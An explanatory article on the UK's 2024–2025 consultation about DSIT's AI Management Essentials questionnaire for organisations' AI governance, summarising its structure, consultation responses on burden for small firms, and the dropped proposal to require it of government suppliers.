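# The UK consultation on the AI Management Essentials tool, 2024–2025, and the government's response

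## What was AI Management Essentials, and what did the government ask about it?

AI Management Essentials (AIME) was a draft questionnaire that organisations could use to check how they manage the artificial intelligence they build or use. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on it for twelve weeks from 6 November 2024 and counted 65 responses, most of them favourable. DSIT then decided not to publish it or make government suppliers complete it. It announced the decision on 6 February 2026, in the government response to its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*.

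### The problem and the origin of the tool

Organisations that want to manage AI responsibly face a large and growing number of standards, regulations and voluntary frameworks. DSIT wrote in its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024), which accompanied the draft, that many organisations struggled to navigate them. DSIT was thinking mainly of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and start-ups.

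Some of the evidence came from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the British market for AI assurance. AI assurance means checking, and communicating, whether an AI system or the organisation behind it meets stated expectations. The study drew on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulation, and 43% of firms reported a limited understanding of the regulatory approach in Britain and elsewhere. Nearly all (98%) knew what a risk assessment was, but only 37% were familiar with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits. These figures cover businesses in general, and DSIT based its claim that small firms had more difficulty mainly on its conversations with industry.

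The same study gives a second motive, which was to increase demand for AI assurance. DSIT estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance in the UK, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion, and that the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035. It attributed weak demand partly to customers who didn't understand the risks of AI or why assurance is useful. A free, simple questionnaire might help a small firm manage AI better, and might also lead it to buy assurance.

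The name "AI Management Essentials" was in use before the consultation, in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). This was the February response to comments on a 2023 white paper, which had proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply, without a new statute. In the response, DSIT promised to launch an "AI Management Essentials scheme" within the year, as a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI products and services. It also promised to consult on making the scheme mandatory in public sector procurement, so that the state's buying power would push the wider economy towards responsible practice.

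A general election in July brought in a Labour government, and Peter Kyle succeeded Michelle Donelan as secretary of state. By November the planned minimum standard for sellers had become a voluntary aid for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. DSIT now hoped "in the medium term" to build the tool into government policy and procurement frameworks, which are standing agreements that set the terms on which public bodies buy from approved suppliers. In the guidance, DSIT was vaguer, writing that there "may be opportunities to explore" the idea in the future. It did not explain the change of emphasis in either document.

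In between, DSIT ran three pilots of a prototype of the tool with industry organisations, then held three workshops: one with regulators and policy makers, one with government departments, and one with SMEs through techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The guidance does not name the pilot organisations or report their results.

Buckley (2024), in *TechUK Hosts Workshop with the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on Forthcoming AI*, described a half-day session on 11 September 2024 with the DSIT unit that was developing the tool. Some participants were impressed that it combined leading frameworks into concise prompts. Members also wondered who in a company should answer it, where the questions came from and why DSIT had chosen them. They discussed how developing AI, which means building or training a system, differs from deploying it, which means using a system at work, often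 after buying it from someone else. The participants belonged to techUK's Digital Ethics working group and probably knew the vocabulary better than most small businesses would, so the session was a weak test of whether an ordinary small firm could cope with the tool.

DSIT launched the consultation on 6 November. Kyle announced it together with the market study at the Financial Times Future of AI Summit, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *DSIT launches ‘Assuring the Future of AI’ report and public consultation*. DSIT planned an online AI Assurance Platform as a single place to find guidance. The platform would also host a set of tools called AI Essentials, and AIME was to be the first.

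The name deliberately echoes Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme for basic cyber security. DSIT wanted AIME to have a similar format to that scheme's online readiness tool, which leads firms preparing for certification through a series of questions. But Cyber Essentials is not a very encouraging precedent for reaching small firms. *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, cites a DSIT survey in which only a tenth of organisations, and a smaller share of SMEs, had heard of the scheme after ten years.

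### What the tool drew on and what it could show

DSIT reviewed the existing literature, picked three prominent frameworks and turned their common themes into questions. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard that sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The EU AI Act is a law with demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank that answered the consultation, summarised these as systems that pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

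Firms can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001 and follow NIST's framework as far as they like, but they must obey the EU Act wherever it applies to them. Completing AIME would not have shown compliance with any of the three. DSIT claimed only that a firm using the tool would be better placed to reach a "foundational level of compliance". The draft does not give the source framework for any of its questions, though the techUK members had asked for something similar two months earlier.

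DSIT intended AI Management Essentials to evaluate an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and processes for governing the AI it develops or uses, rather than its AI products. A company could keep a complete inventory of its systems and review its AI policy twice a year while running a chatbot that gave customers wrong answers, and the questionnaire included no test of the chatbot's answers. Use was voluntary and did not lead to a certificate, and the draft made no provision for an independent outside body to check an organisation's responses.

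### The questionnaire

The draft, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), has ten sections under three themes. Each section opens with a statement of good practice, such as "We effectively manage any risks caused by our AI systems", followed by numbered items to answer, which test whether the statement is true. Counting each part of a split question separately, there are 54 items, 29 of them under the theme of managing risks.

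| Theme | Section | Sample item, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 1. AI system record | 1.1: Do you keep a record of the AI you develop and use? |
| Internal processes | 2. AI policy | 2.4: Does your policy make clear who is responsible for what? |
| Internal processes | 3. Fairness | 3.2: Have you defined fairness for systems that directly affect people? |
| Managing risks | 4. Impact assessment | 4.1.2: Can you identify effects on people's physical or psychological wellbeing? |
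| Managing risks | 5. Risk assessment | 5.5: Have you set conditions under which you would stop using a system? |
| Managing risks | 6. Data management | 6.2: Do you document where your development data came from? |
| Managing risks | 7. Bias mitigation | 7.2: Do you have full records of the training data behind AI you buy in? |
| Managing risks | 8. Data protection | 8.2: Do you keep a record of every personal data breach? |
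| Communication | 9. Issue reporting | 9.2: Can people report problems anonymously or in confidence? |
| Communication | 10. Third party communication | 10.2: Do interested parties get technical documentation in a suitable form? |

The item numbers here follow the PDF. The web edition, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, has an extra item on universal human rights in section 4, so its item on societies and the environment is 4.1.4 instead of 4.1.3.

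All 54 items are multiple choice. For 29 of them, the only options are yes and no. Another 19 offer "yes, for all", "yes, for some" and "not for any", so that a firm with several AI systems can report that its practice varies between them. The remaining six concern how often or how fully the firm does something, such as whether it reviews its AI policy at least twice a year, once a year, or less than once a year. There is no space for comments, and users need not attach evidence.

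Short explanations of technical terms appear next to the items. DSIT distinguished bias, a statistical feature of a process, from unfairness, the outcome when someone applies a biased process in the real world, so the two have separate sections. Other explanations are rules of thumb. A "timely" reply to a reported concern is one sent within 72 hours, a figure DSIT borrowed from the deadline for reporting data breaches under data protection law. An AI system has a "direct impact" on individuals if it makes decisions about them, processes their personal data or has them as its end users, so the term covers chatbots and image generators as well as profiling algorithms.

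Some answers let a firm skip items. A firm that keeps no record of its AI systems answers "no" to item 1.1 and goes straight to section 2. If it also has no AI policy, it skips to section 3, and if none of its AI directly affects individuals, it skips the rest of that section after one item. A firm that does not train or fine-tune its own systems skips four items on development data and goes to item 6.6, which is about contracts with outside companies that process personal data. A user who skipped as many items as the rules allow would answer 26 of the 54.

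Skipping questions is convenient, but the organisations with the most to learn would see the fewest. Items 2.2 to 2.4 describe what an AI policy should do: be available to all staff, help them judge whether AI suits a task, and assign responsibilities. In an interactive version, a firm without a policy would never see these items. CIPL asked DSIT to offer the full text alongside any decision tree, though its reason was flexibility. The routing also had errors. For example, a firm that reports having no channel for raising concerns (item 9.1) skips to 9.4, where it must say whether its reporting procedures are transparent.

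DSIT expected the work to fall to one or more people with a broad view of how the organisation runs. It suggested a chief technology officer or software engineer for the technical items, with help from an AI ethics officer or a human resources manager if the firm had one.

### The parts that respondents did not see

The questionnaire was one of three planned components. DSIT also intended to give users a rating for each section, calculated from their answers, and a set of recommended actions. It left both out of the consultation and said it would develop them afterwards.

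The omission of ratings and recommendations matters a good deal for a tool of this kind. A firm without an AI policy learns nothing new from answering a question about whether it has one. It would have learned what to do next from the recommendations, which could have made up for the items it had skipped. Without the ratings, respondents had to guess how severe the scoring would be, and whether a five-person company that reviews its records once a year would look negligent or sound. According to the government response, some worried about the resources small organisations would need for the practices "required to score highly", although no scoring system existed at the time. Others asked for concrete recommendations, and DSIT replied that it had always meant to supply them. The complaint that the tool identified problems without helping to solve them is therefore a fair criticism of the draft,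 but applies less to the product DSIT had in mind.

### What DSIT asked

On the consultation page, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*, the department invited views from anyone interested, and in particular from start-ups and SMEs that develop or use AI. It put eleven questions about the tool:

- **Impressions.** What respondents thought of the tool in general (1).
- **Structure and format.** Whether the structure made sense (2), whether they would change the order (3), and whether an interactive decision tree, loosely based on the Cyber Essentials readiness tool, would be easy to use (4).
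- **Items.** Which ones were hard to answer (5), which were unnecessary (6), which were helpful (7), and what was missing (8).
- **Burden and procurement.** Whether the tool was too burdensome or unrealistic for organisations with few resources (9), whether requiring government's AI suppliers to complete it would give them an incentive to manage AI responsibly (10), and whether such a requirement could harm competition, for instance by weighing more heavily on SMEs (11).

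Some submissions number the consultation questions differently from the government's response. CIPL, ICAEW and Penketh (2025), in *BCS’ Response* on behalf of the Chartered Institute for IT, number them 1 to 11. The PDF edition of DSIT's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) numbers the same questions 6 to 16, so question 5 in these submissions is question 10 in the response. DSIT mentions sixteen questions in all but does not discuss the first five, which presumably asked respondents about themselves.

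The wording of the questions limits what the answers can prove. Question 10 is about incentives, so a respondent could agree that a requirement would change suppliers' behaviour and still think the requirement a bad idea. DSIT was asking how to improve a tool it still planned to release. It did not ask in any of the eleven questions whether it should publish the tool, or whether the respondent's own organisation would use it.

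DSIT told respondents that they did not have to complete the self-assessment and that general feedback was welcome, so a favourable answer might come from someone who had worked through the tool or someone who had only skimmed it. ICAEW's submission is a useful exception, because it reports what happened when SMEs tried the draft.

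## Could small organisations answer the questionnaire?

The SMEs that tried the draft for ICAEW thought it could be useful, but said that completing it effectively in its current state would be difficult and unrealistic. They weren't convinced that the benefits would justify the effort. ICAEW did not say in these answers how many firms took part. It also has an interest in the matter, since it suggested that chartered accountants could advise small businesses on the questionnaire.

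### Who else answered

The law firm Cripps ran the largest of the published exercises. It brought together 49 people from large companies, smaller businesses and educational institutions, about half of them qualified lawyers, and divided them into four groups. All four discussed the tool's structure, but for consultation questions 5 to 9 each group took different sections of the questionnaire, so a comment on a particular item comes from perhaps a dozen people. The response is therefore better evidence of what readers found difficult than of how many had difficulty. Kenyon and Holman (2025), the partners who led the work, put its length at 12,000 words.

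BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, brought together six specialist members. Penketh attributed most of the opinions to them by name, so their disagreements are easy to follow. CIPL drew partly on its earlier research into 20 leading organisations. A law firm and more than 85 member companies fund it, so it judges what small firms can manage only indirectly. Responsible AI UK (2025), a research network, asked the lead researchers on projects it funds for comments and combined their replies. Its response is dated 3 February 2025, five days after the consultation closed.

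The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland (2025), a professional body, also answered all the questions. Its comments on particular items should be read with caution, because it discussed an "Ethical AI" section and an item on the number of staff dedicated to AI governance, neither of which is in the draft that DSIT published. A search found no submissions from BSI (the national standards body), techUK or civil society groups.

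### A ten-person firm with a chatbot

Suppose a ten-person firm pays a monthly fee for a chatbot that answers customers' questions on its website. The firm did not build the chatbot and knows little about how it works.

Under DSIT's guidance to item 3.1, a chatbot has a direct impact on individuals, so the firm answers "yes" and must then say, at item 3.2, whether it has a clear definition of fairness for the chatbot. It probably doesn't, so it moves on to the questions on impact and risk. At item 5.3.1 it must say whether it monitors its AI for general errors and failures. One of the groups at Cripps thought this would be hard for most organisations that don't develop AI, because they can't access the underlying mechanism. The group was happier with item 5.3.2, because most businesses can tell whether a product is performing as they expected.

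The firm doesn't train or fine-tune AI, so at item 6.1 it skips to item 6.6, on written contracts for the handling of personal data. It has only accepted the vendor's terms online, so it may be unsure whether that counts. The Cripps group that reviewed this section warned that organisations might think only of bespoke signed contracts and forget the terms they accept whenever they use an online service.

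Item 7.2 is the hardest for the firm. It concerns whether a buyer of AI has records of "the full extent of the data" used to train it. CIPL thought firms were generally unlikely to be able to say yes, since many vendors don't provide comprehensive documents about their training data. It made an exception for the companies behind large language models, the text-generating systems that many chatbots run on, though even their documents might fall short of the "full extent". CENTRIC, a security research centre that has worked on AI tools for law enforcement and contributed to the Responsible AI UK response, described those companies' lack of transparency about their training data as a significant and growing problem. On either view, the ten-person firm has to answer "not for any".

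That answer sends the firm past item 7.3, on due diligence, to item 7.4. Yet DSIT's explanation of due diligence includes asking the vendor for the results of a bias audit and reviewing them, which a firm could do without any record of the training data. The firm therefore skips the question covering the most practical step a buyer could take. CIPL suggested two changes, either of which would have given the firm something it could act on. One was to drop the words "the full extent", so that a summary of the data would do, and the other was to ask whether the firm had reviewed whatever documentation was available.

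The questionnaire's length is a smaller problem. If the firm answered "yes" to item 3.1 and "no" or "not for any" to everything else, it would see only 27 of the 54 items. But several of those 27 concern things that only the vendor knows or controls.

### Separate routes for developers and deployers

For this reason, respondents wanted the tool to separate developers from deployers at the start. Cripps's participants agreed almost unanimously that the early questions should establish what kind of organisation was answering and what AI it used, so that the rest could be tailored to it. ICAEW proposed opening with questions about the use of third-party tools. It wanted a technical version for developers and a less technical one for everyone else, focused on how a firm introduces and monitors AI. This would also make the recommended actions clearer, because they would reflect how much control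 the firm had over the model. DSIT reported that multiple routes through the questionnaire were a recurring theme across all 65 responses.

The draft already had a branching question of this kind at item 6.1, but DSIT placed it more than halfway through and did not use the answer to determine which later items applied. The firm still has to answer item 7.1, on reducing bias related to the training data of its systems, and section 10, on supplying documentation to interested parties. CIPL thought section 10 was relevant only to AI providers and asked DSIT to make that clear. Cripps reported a more useful idea, that a deployer should perhaps request technical documentation from the developer. A deployer's version of the questionnaire could have covered this instead.

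Item 6.1 was also unclear. Cripps's reviewers pointed out that most organisations help to develop a model simply by continuing to use it. They doubted that DSIT had this in mind, but a cautious firm might answer "yes" and then have to answer questions about data preparation.

Separate routes would have removed questions that deployers couldn't answer, but wouldn't have given them the missing information. ICAEW suggested that vendors provide it by sharing their own AIME answers with customers or supplying independent assurance reports on how they manage AI. Cripps's participants wanted section 9 to establish whether a deployer could escalate a fault to the developer, who is often the only party able to fix it. Some firms, such as those that buy a model and fine-tune it, would have needed both routes because they depend on the vendor's records and also have their own development data.

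### Unclear terms and missing answers

A firm has to decide which of its tools count as AI before it can answer the questionnaire. DSIT defined AI systems as products, tools, applications or devices that use AI models, but it did not define AI, as ICAEW pointed out. Many SMEs can't distinguish AI from other automation. Some use it unknowingly inside software they bought for another purpose, and some vendors advertise products as AI that don't use it. Responsible AI UK added that businesses often know AI tools by other names, such as automated fraud detection. If the list of systems at item 1.1 is wrong, many of the later answers will be wrong too.

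CIPL recommended the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". That definition would suit a start-up selling in several countries, but it probably wouldn't help a shopkeeper decide whether stock-control software counts as an AI system. A list of everyday examples might help more.

Staffing was another difficulty, as ICAEW thought a small business was unlikely to have people in the roles that DSIT suggested. Gill Ringland told Penketh for the BCS response that in many SMEs the chief executive is also head of technology and human resources manager, and would give the assessment low priority because it isn't clear what it would achieve. The knowledge that goes with these roles matters more than the titles. ICAEW expected SMEs to need consultants and asked the government to make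 them cheaper, as it does for cyber security through the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Advisor scheme.

In a team of ten, colleagues can often guess who made an anonymous complaint. CIPL doubted that small firms could offer the anonymity or confidentiality described in item 9.2, and proposed asking them instead whether they ensure that people who report concerns don't suffer for it.

Fairness and bias caused more debate. DSIT's definition implies that unfairness always begins with bias. The Cripps group on fairness replied that an organisation could use an unbiased system to discriminate against certain people, and that one with plenty of checks might still harm people because the developer had trained the system on biased data. The group therefore linked fairness mainly to how an organisation uses AI, and bias to the data behind it. This distinction is easier to apply than DSIT's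 definition because it ties each problem to someone who can act on it. CIPL wanted to move the bias items into the fairness section. Researchers at Responsible AI UK saw that merging the two sections would shorten the tool, but considered both ideas important enough to assess separately.

Respondents also disagreed about which systems the fairness section should cover. SMEs told ICAEW that item 3.2 was hard to apply to software that chases clients for information or extracts data from invoices. Such software may process personal data, which DSIT counts as direct impact, but it is hard to say what fairness would mean for it. CIPL suggested limiting item 3.1 to systems that play a part in legal or similarly significant decisions. Cripps's group preferred to broaden it so that firms would also consider employees who might lose their jobs. CIPL's wording would suit the ten-person firm better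 because it would probably take the chatbot out of section 3, but many firms would then never reach a question about fairness.

Item 7.4 is about whether a firm has processes to comply with bias rules in "international or domestic regulation". ICAEW thought the item defeated the tool's purpose of distilling those rules for people who didn't know them. A firm able to find and follow every relevant rule on bias could probably do the same for the rest of AI regulation, and would have little use for AIME. Cripps's reviewers also thought the item was too difficult for most deployers, though they liked that it might draw managers' attention to their legal obligations. Naming the main laws beside the item could address both points.

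The answer options also caused problems. Item 4.1 begins with the words "where appropriate" but allows only yes or no, so ICAEW asked for a "not applicable" option. Without one, the best answer available to a developer that buys no AI is "not for any" on item 7.2, the same answer as a buyer that has failed to obtain the records. ICAEW also wanted an "I don't know" option, with advice on how to find out. Steve Sands, a security consultant in the BCS group, suggested "in progress" for items such as 1.1, so that a firm halfway through its inventory could continue with the section instead of skipping it. CIPL proposed an optional notes box after each question.

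### What respondents wanted to add

Researchers in the Responsible AI UK network wanted a section on who is accountable when things go wrong. CIPL wrote that the questionnaire had no questions on accountability and responsibility, but item 2.4 is about roles and responsibilities in the AI policy, and item 9.3 is about who deals with escalated concerns. However, a firm with no AI policy and no reporting channel would skip both items, and neither covers who is accountable for what a system does.

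Training was another gap. Adrian Hopgood, an emeritus professor of intelligent systems in the BCS group, believed that sections 6 and 7 assumed some understanding of how AI works and where it falls short, so he thought the tool needed questions about decision-makers' training and experience. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland asked for a question on how often staff receive training and what it covers.

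CIPL also proposed asking whether anyone had tested the accuracy of a system's results. Item 5.3.2 is similar, but a firm with low expectations of its chatbot can truthfully report that it performs as expected. For the ten-person firm, an accuracy item might have been the most useful in the questionnaire. An employee could put fifty typical customer questions to the chatbot and check the replies without the vendor's help.

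Hopgood thought DSIT had concentrated on the risks of AI and overlooked its benefits. He recommended a section on what a firm wants AI to achieve and how it will plan, introduce and test it. Responsible AI UK suggested that firms consider the dangers of not using AI, such as losing business to competitors or being unable to counter AI-driven cyber attacks. CIPL wanted an opening question on why the firm had chosen AI over alternatives such as traditional software.

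Cripps suggested the most additions. All its participants were surprised that sustainability had no section of its own, and all wanted some mention of intellectual property. Other suggestions included explaining how a system reaches its conclusions and keeping a human involved in critical decisions. A minority objected that the tool was already long and challenging for SMEs. As a compromise, the participants proposed making room by merging sections, for instance impact with risk assessment, and data management with data protection. But merging sections would save a small firm work only if some of the items were also removed.

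### Was it too much to ask?

Two respondents that criticised the draft in detail still judged it manageable. CIPL described it as concise, plainly written and a suitable length for SMEs, and did not find it overly burdensome apart from the few items it had listed as difficult. It added that use was voluntary, so firms could decide whether the tool suited them. Responsible AI UK considered none of the questions superfluous and argued that many matched existing data protection risk assessments. Much of section 8 does cover things that a business holding customers' details should be doing anyway.

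Cripps's groups generally felt that DSIT had designed the tool well for start-ups and SMEs, though they also suggested many corrections. One participant thought it was accessible because a firm could assess itself without consultants and complete one section at a time. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, found it "clear and easy to understand" in *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*. The interactive version, which would have shown users one question at a time, also had wide support.

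The best evidence in the tool's favour comes from ICAEW, its harshest critic in this group. A couple of the SMEs had never thought of having an AI policy until item 2.1, a yes-or-no question, prompted them to consider one. They would have liked guidance on what to put in it.

BCS's members were divided. Sands and Alan Brown, a professor of digital economy, thought the tool manageable, especially as a decision tree. Brown expected the main burden to be the time spent thinking about the questions, which he regarded as the real value of the exercise. Luke Farley, who runs an AI consultancy, saw the tool as a compliance list better suited to larger businesses. He feared it would discourage small firms from experimenting, and suggested renaming it so that they wouldn't open it expecting to learn how to adopt AI. DSIT also found mixed views among the 65 responses on how burdensome the tool would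 be.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the burden. Answering "no" takes a firm very little effort, but understanding the question may take longer, and putting the missing practice in place can take a lot of staff time. Responsible AI UK was thinking mainly of the questions themselves, whereas ICAEW also counted the work of closing the gaps they exposed. On whether small firms would understand the questions, the views of SMEs that tried the draft deserve more weight than those of researchers and policy specialists, who already know the vocabulary. The claim that the tool would frighten firms away from AI is weaker. Some of ICAEW's SMEs said businesses might well choose not to use AI after seeing the tool, but nobody tested this prediction.

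One participant in the Cripps exercise, who runs an SME, liked the questionnaire's format, was glad that it wasn't wordy and didn't complain that it was difficult, but couldn't see the point of completing it. Cyber Essentials leads to a certificate that a firm can show to other businesses, and the participant asked, if AIME offered nothing similar, "why would I bother with it?"

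## Should government suppliers have had to complete it?

In consultation question 10, DSIT described a model in which organisations supplying government with AI products and services would have to complete AIME "to demonstrate baseline responsible AI management processes". This could have given SMEs a reason to complete it, but DSIT was only exploring the idea and later dropped it.

DSIT did not say whether suppliers would need a minimum score, who would read their answers, or what would happen to a supplier that answered "no" to every question. Cripps's participants couldn't tell how much the answers would count when officials compared bids.

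The proposal would also have made the questionnaire part of bidding for government contracts. A bidder might win a contract by answering falsely, an incentive that a firm doesn't have when it uses AIME privately to find its own weaknesses.

### Would firms have managed AI better?

DSIT reported that an overwhelming majority of respondents expected a requirement for government suppliers to create a strong incentive. CIPL expected this because firms often adopt responsible practices to satisfy their customers. ICAEW was confident that a requirement would influence firms that already held government contracts, but said only that it "could" influence those hoping to win one.

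Gill Ringland told Penketh that few multinational suppliers would produce special versions to win British business, and suggested following ISO standards instead. But a multinational could complete a multiple-choice form with little effort. The objection would be stronger if suppliers had to change their products for the UK.

Cyber Essentials provides some evidence, because some government contracts require it. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse. The most common main reason they gave for first becoming certified was that government contracts required it (35%). So buyers can get firms to join a scheme by requiring it in contracts. But the survey covered only organisations that had joined, so it can't show how many others gave up bidding instead. Those that joined also received a certificate, which AIME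 did not offer.

ICAEW doubted that SMEs would hear about the tool or see its benefit, especially without a certificate. It put awareness of Cyber Essentials at a tenth. The government survey behind that figure also found that a fifth of organisations had controls in all five technical areas the scheme covers. Ipsos' *Cyber Security Breaches 2024* puts awareness among businesses at 12%. The latest figures, in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), are a little better: 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme, 24% had all five controls and 5% held the certificate.

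ICAEW's point that SMEs were less aware of Cyber Essentials than other organisations holds in the latest survey only for the smallest firms. Of businesses with fewer than ten employees, 14% knew of the scheme, compared with 25% of those with 10 to 49, 56% of those with 50 to 249 and 64% of large businesses.

Low awareness is a bigger problem for a voluntary tool than for a compulsory one. If government suppliers had been required to complete AIME, bidders would have found it in the tender documents, though firms that never sell to the state would not have. Five in six businesses still don't recognise the name Cyber Essentials, so the government's earlier hope that its buying power would change practice across the economy looks optimistic.

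### What would a completed form have proved?

ICAEW said that completing the tool would not necessarily prove anything. Suppliers didn't have to provide evidence, so a business could answer "yes" to every question.

Buyers would also have learned less from honest answers than it appeared, because most items record whether a process exists, not whether it is any good. Cripps gave the example of two firms that both answer "yes" at item 2.1, one with a thorough AI policy and the other with an incoherent one. ICAEW warned that firms might falsely reassure themselves in the same way. An SME, for example, might diligently collect documents from its vendors after asking them the wrong questions.

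Cripps's reviewers found a subtler problem with item 7.1, which covers whether a firm acts against foreseeable harmful or unfair bias related to the training data of its AI systems. Firm Y uses only a few AI systems and takes a single measure against bias in them, so it answers "yes, for all". Firm Z applies a suite of measures to most, but not all, of its systems, so it has to answer "yes, for some". Cripps considered Firm Z's management of AI more comprehensive but expected it to score lower.

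That was an assumption, because DSIT had not published a scoring rule. But the answers recorded only how many systems a firm covered, not what it did to them, so no rule based on this item alone could have put Z ahead without rewarding firms for covering fewer systems. DSIT could have scored the two firms equally by giving "all" and "some" the same marks, but then a firm that protected one of its ten systems would have scored as well as one that protected all ten.

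Y's higher score isn't absurd, though, because some of Z's systems have no protection against bias, and a department about to buy one of them would want to know. The department could not have learned from Z's answer which ones they were. One of Cripps's groups suggested prompting firms to complete the questionnaire separately for each use of AI, or at least explaining the implications of giving one answer for all of them. Separate answers would have been much more useful to a buyer, but a supplier with ten systems might have had to complete the questionnaire ten times.

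Most of Cripps's participants thought yes-or-no questions were too simple and open to abuse, particularly if AIME became compulsory in procurement. A "sizeable minority" disagreed, accepting that the tool would sometimes record a wrong answer because they cared more that large numbers of organisations new to AI could use it. This is a good argument for a private self-assessment, where a wrong answer mainly misleads the firm that gives it, but a much weaker one for a tender, where a bidder that exaggerates can win the contract over an honest competitor.

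Self-assessment can still have a place in procurement. The basic level of Cyber Essentials is a self-assessment that an assessor verifies, and firms can also pay for independent testing under Cyber Essentials Plus. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025. However, it is easier for an assessor to test whether a firewall works than to judge whether a firm's definition of fairness is adequate.

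Alan Brown, one of the BCS experts, warned that vendors might give superficial answers on the form unless procurement teams had the expertise to interpret them.

### Would small suppliers have lost out?

ICAEW believed that SMEs would find the questionnaire harder to complete than larger businesses with established processes, and might lose contracts to them. It also said that requiring the questionnaire would add to the existing requirements for public sector suppliers. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland agreed, and recommended a simplified version or extra help for SMEs. CIPD also called for more support for SMEs "to level the playing field" if the tool became part of procurement.

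Responsible AI UK expected no adverse effect on competition. It again mentioned the overlap with data protection requirements, though this does not cover the items on fairness or the environment. It also considered the questionnaire useful for self-reflection by small firms, but a firm that benefited in this way could still lose its bid.

The BCS experts disagreed. Brown thought vendors should be providing this essential information anyway. Steve Sands also did not think it would be a great burden, and said that forcing suppliers to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 would be much more onerous. Ringland thought competition would suffer, because SMEs would have extra work while larger organisations could claim to conform to international standards. Sands and ICAEW may both be right, since Sands compared AIME with a stricter requirement, while ICAEW compared it with having no requirement.

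Overall, Cripps's participants considered the requirement a good idea and thought a common minimum standard might make competition fairer. The drawbacks they listed were the cost to smaller organisations, the risk of fewer bids, and possible delays to procurement. One participant called applying a single standard to every AI system, whatever its risk, "a rather blunt approach". Cripps presumed that the weight given to AIME would depend on the risk, but its participants said tailored approaches were "unheard of" in their experience of government contracts.

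No respondent estimated how many hours the form would take or how many small firms would stop bidding. ICAEW's concern is plausible, because the work would not shrink with the value of the contract. But DSIT's wording would have required suppliers only to complete the tool, so a small supplier with many "no" answers could still have bid. How much those answers hurt its chances would have depended on their weighting, which DSIT had not settled.

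### What councils wanted

The most detailed case for a requirement came from buyers. *DSIT Consultation* is a joint submission by the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents English councils; Socitm, an association of digital leaders in public services; Solace, a network for council chief executives and other senior staff; and iNetwork, a partnership of local public bodies in northern England.

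The LGA wanted AIME to be mandatory across public sector procurement, for suppliers of every size. It wrote that existing voluntary codes gave councils little help in judging whether they could trust the companies that sell them AI. Some councils employ specialists in buying technology, but others rely on small teams, and councils often struggle to get the information they need from the few large vendors that dominate the market. The LGA believed that large vendors fell outside the tool's scope, but DSIT had allowed organisations of any size to use AIME, and question 10 made no exception for large suppliers.

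The LGA took almost the opposite view to ICAEW on small suppliers, and thought AIME could encourage more of them to enter council markets. It didn't explain how, but presumably a recognised form would give an unfamiliar company a way to show buyers how it manages AI.

A requirement limited to central government's frameworks would have missed many council purchases. DSIT was discussing AIME with the Crown Commercial Service, a central buying organisation, but councils also use frameworks run by independent, local government-led bodies. The LGA wanted those bodies involved. It also asked DSIT to fit AIME around the data protection and equality impact assessments that councils already carry out, so that overstretched staff would not have to repeat work.

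Even a requirement covering every new contract would have missed some AI. Suppliers are increasingly adding it to products that councils already use, often without a new procurement process, which leaves the council no tender in which to ask for the form. The LGA doubted that these suppliers would complete AIME voluntarily unless they got something comparable to a Cyber Essentials certificate in return. It also noted that DSIT had given no guidance on how often a firm should repeat the assessment. A certificate that expired every year, as Cyber Essentials certificates do, would partly solve this problem, provided that councils could insist on renewal under existing contracts.

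The LGA thought self-assessment undermined trust in what it called "a market rife with inflated claims". It asked for space for suppliers to explain their answers and upload supporting documents. It also wanted multiple-choice or scaled answers, though 25 of the 54 items already had three options. It proposed a certificate, a central register of certified organisations, and third-party verification, particularly for high-risk uses.

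### What the remedies would have cost

No respondent put a price on these proposals, but it is fairly clear who would have borne the cost.

| Remedy | Suggested by | Main benefit | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded evidence | LGA | Buyers can check claims | Suppliers prepare the documents and buyers read them |
| Certificate | LGA, ICAEW | Firms have something to show customers | Suppliers, probably through a fee, and whoever runs the scheme |
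| Outside checks for high-risk uses | LGA | Buyers need not rely on the supplier's word | Suppliers or buyers pay the assessors |
| More weight for higher-risk systems | CIPL | Low-risk suppliers do less | Buyers classify each purchase |
| Accepting other certifications | CIPL | Certified firms avoid duplicate work | Buyers decide which certifications are equivalent |
| Support for SMEs | CIPD, ICAEW | Small firms can compete | Mainly the taxpayer |

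Having suppliers upload evidence would have been simple to introduce, but it would have left most of the work to procurement teams. If twenty councils were considering the same supplier, each might have had to read its AI policy. The LGA recognised that councils' capacity and skills varied. It suggested that public buying organisations coordinate outside checks through their frameworks, which would make better use of the limited number of auditors.

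A certificate would have saved buyers from repeating the same checks. In the Cyber Essentials evaluation, 48% of scheme users said they saved time on due diligence when a potential supplier had the basic certificate, and 59% said so when it had the independently tested Plus version. Among suppliers, 76% said certification reduced the checks their customers demanded. These are the opinions of firms that chose to join the scheme, but they suggest that a certificate can recover some of its cost.

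The LGA proposed a certificate for vendors "that complete AIME". If completing the form were enough to earn it, the certificate would have had all the form's weaknesses while looking more authoritative. Proper verification needs assessors, and DSIT counted more than 900 of them for Cyber Essentials. AIME would have needed assessors who could also judge bias controls and impact assessments.

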